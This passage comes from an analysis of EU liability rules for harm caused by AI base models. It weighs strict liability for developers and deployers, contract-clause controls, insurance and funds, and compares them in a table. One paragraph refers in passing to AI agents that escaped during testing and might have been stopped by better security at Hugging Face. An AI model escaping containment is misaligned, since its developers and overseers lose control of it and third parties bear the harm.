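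Bertolini makes a more basic objection. He finds no evidence that product liability leads companies to invest more in safety, and credits safety regulation and the fear of a bad reputation instead. He would therefore hold liable whoever is easiest to find and best able to spread the cost, rather than whoever could have prevented the harm. But the evidence comes from a directive that few victims used, so it seldom cost companies anything and could hardly have changed their behaviour. Safety regulation is also a weak substitute here, because the AI Act does not require a base model to be accurate.

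Kahn lists other drawbacks of strict liability for developers. It might not work, and it could discourage companies from releasing open models, because a developer cannot recall or correct copies that people have downloaded. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on an online forum, proposes that whoever deploys an open model should be liable. That would protect victims only if the deployer could pay the damages, and the error would remain in every other copy. Kahn also warns that developers might move into their customers' markets. If the developer had to pay for the triage assistant's mistakes, it might prefer to sell its own assistant and keep the profit. The victim would gain a defendant with more money, but small European software companies could lose their business.

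Most of these objections do not apply in testing. The developer designs the test, decides how far to reduce the safeguards, and can disconnect the agent from the internet, and no customer's carelessness could have contributed. OpenAI's proposals would require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the agents, but it would be far more expensive for every company on the internet to prepare for escaped agents than for a few laboratories to contain them.

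### The options compared

The table compares the main proposals with current law. "Wider product liability" means amending the new directive, for example by naming base models as products. A fund would pay victims from industry contributions.

| Option | Who pays the victim first | Harms covered | What the victim must prove | Reach to base models | Cost to small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revived AI Liability Directive | The party at fault, often the deployer | Whatever national law compensates | Fault, damage and most of the causal chain | Weak, unless the text names model developers | Low; mainly the cost of disclosing evidence |
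| Strict liability for the deployer or operator | The company that used the system on the victim | Harm from high-risk systems, as far as national law compensates it | Damage, and that the system caused it | Only through recourse | High, mainly for insurance |
| Strict liability for the model developer | The developer | Could include companies' losses and harm during testing | Damage, and that the model caused it | Direct | Low at first; later perhaps dearer models and fewer open ones |
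| Software liability regulation | Mostly the software's maker | Could add discrimination and pure economic loss | Fault for some software, only damage and cause for the rest | Direct, if models count as software | High, because it also covers ordinary programs |
| Wider product liability | The system provider or the developer | Injury, private property and data, plus anything legislators add | Defect, damage and cause, with presumptions | Direct, if the text names models | Moderate |
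| Control of contract clauses | Same as today | Companies' own losses and what they have paid to victims | Same as today | Through recourse without the cap | Negative for most system providers, though model prices may rise |
| Compulsory insurance or a fund | The insurer or the fund | Same as the liability rule; a fund could cover more | Same as the liability rule; a fund could ask for less | Only if developers contribute | Premiums or levies; some firms may find no insurer |
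| No new law | The system provider for injuries, the deployer for most other harm | Injury, private property and data; otherwise national, equality and data protection law | Defect or fault, except in discrimination claims | Through component claims and contracts | Legal advice in each country, and losses above the developer's cap |

A revived directive would help most with claims that product liability excludes, such as a lender's careless use of a biased credit score. It would reach base models only if it let courts order developers to disclose their tests, which the 2022 text did not. It would also face the same governments that resisted it in 2024.

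Strict liability for the operator would serve victims best, and for that reason it would be hardest on small deployers. A two-doctor medical practice would have to insure against errors in software it cannot inspect. The rule would be fair to small deployers only if recourse worked, so it should come with control of contract clauses.

Strict liability for the developer would remove only the need to prove carelessness or a defect, so it would not by itself solve the problem of base models. The asthma patient would still have to show that the model, not the software company's prompts, caused his injury, which is the hardest part of his case. He would usually do better to sue the software company. Strict liability makes much more sense for harm during testing, when nobody else has built anything around the model. A law limited to such harm would be short, would cost small firms almost nothing,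 and would fill a gap that no other option in the table fills without special wording.

Under the software liability regulation that Hacker proposed, courts would not have to decide whether a program counts as AI. The regulation would also cover thousands of small companies whose software has nothing to do with foundation models, which makes it the most ambitious option and probably the least likely to pass.

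Amending the Product Liability Directive would take much less text. One sentence could name base models as products, and another could extend the presumptions to defective components. These changes would settle the main doubts about the patient's claim against the developer, but they would not help the rejected job applicant. Governments that have only just written the directive into national law, or have yet to do so, are also unlikely to welcome a change soon.

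Regulating contract clauses, as Zenner advocates, would not help the patient, but it would change who finally bears the loss more than any other option. In the worked case, the developer's share rises from €30,000 to €180,000 when its liability cap is void. The rule should apply even if the contract chooses Irish law, or the large developers will escape it. Legislators could limit the ban on caps to cases where the developer knew of a flaw and did not disclose it, leaving the parties to negotiate liability for ordinary errors.

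Insurance and funds can provide money to pay for harm, but they don't determine who should owe it. Compulsory insurance works for cars because insurers have long records of accidents, but they have no such records for base models. A fund could pay the victims of an insolvent software company or an unidentified agent. If every developer paid the same levy, however, the levy would give careless developers no reason to improve, so contributions would have to rise with the harm each developer's models cause.

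Without a new law, the first injured claimants will have to test the revised directive in court at their own expense. Companies deciding what to build on base models have to sign the developers' terms long before a court can rule on whether a model is a product.
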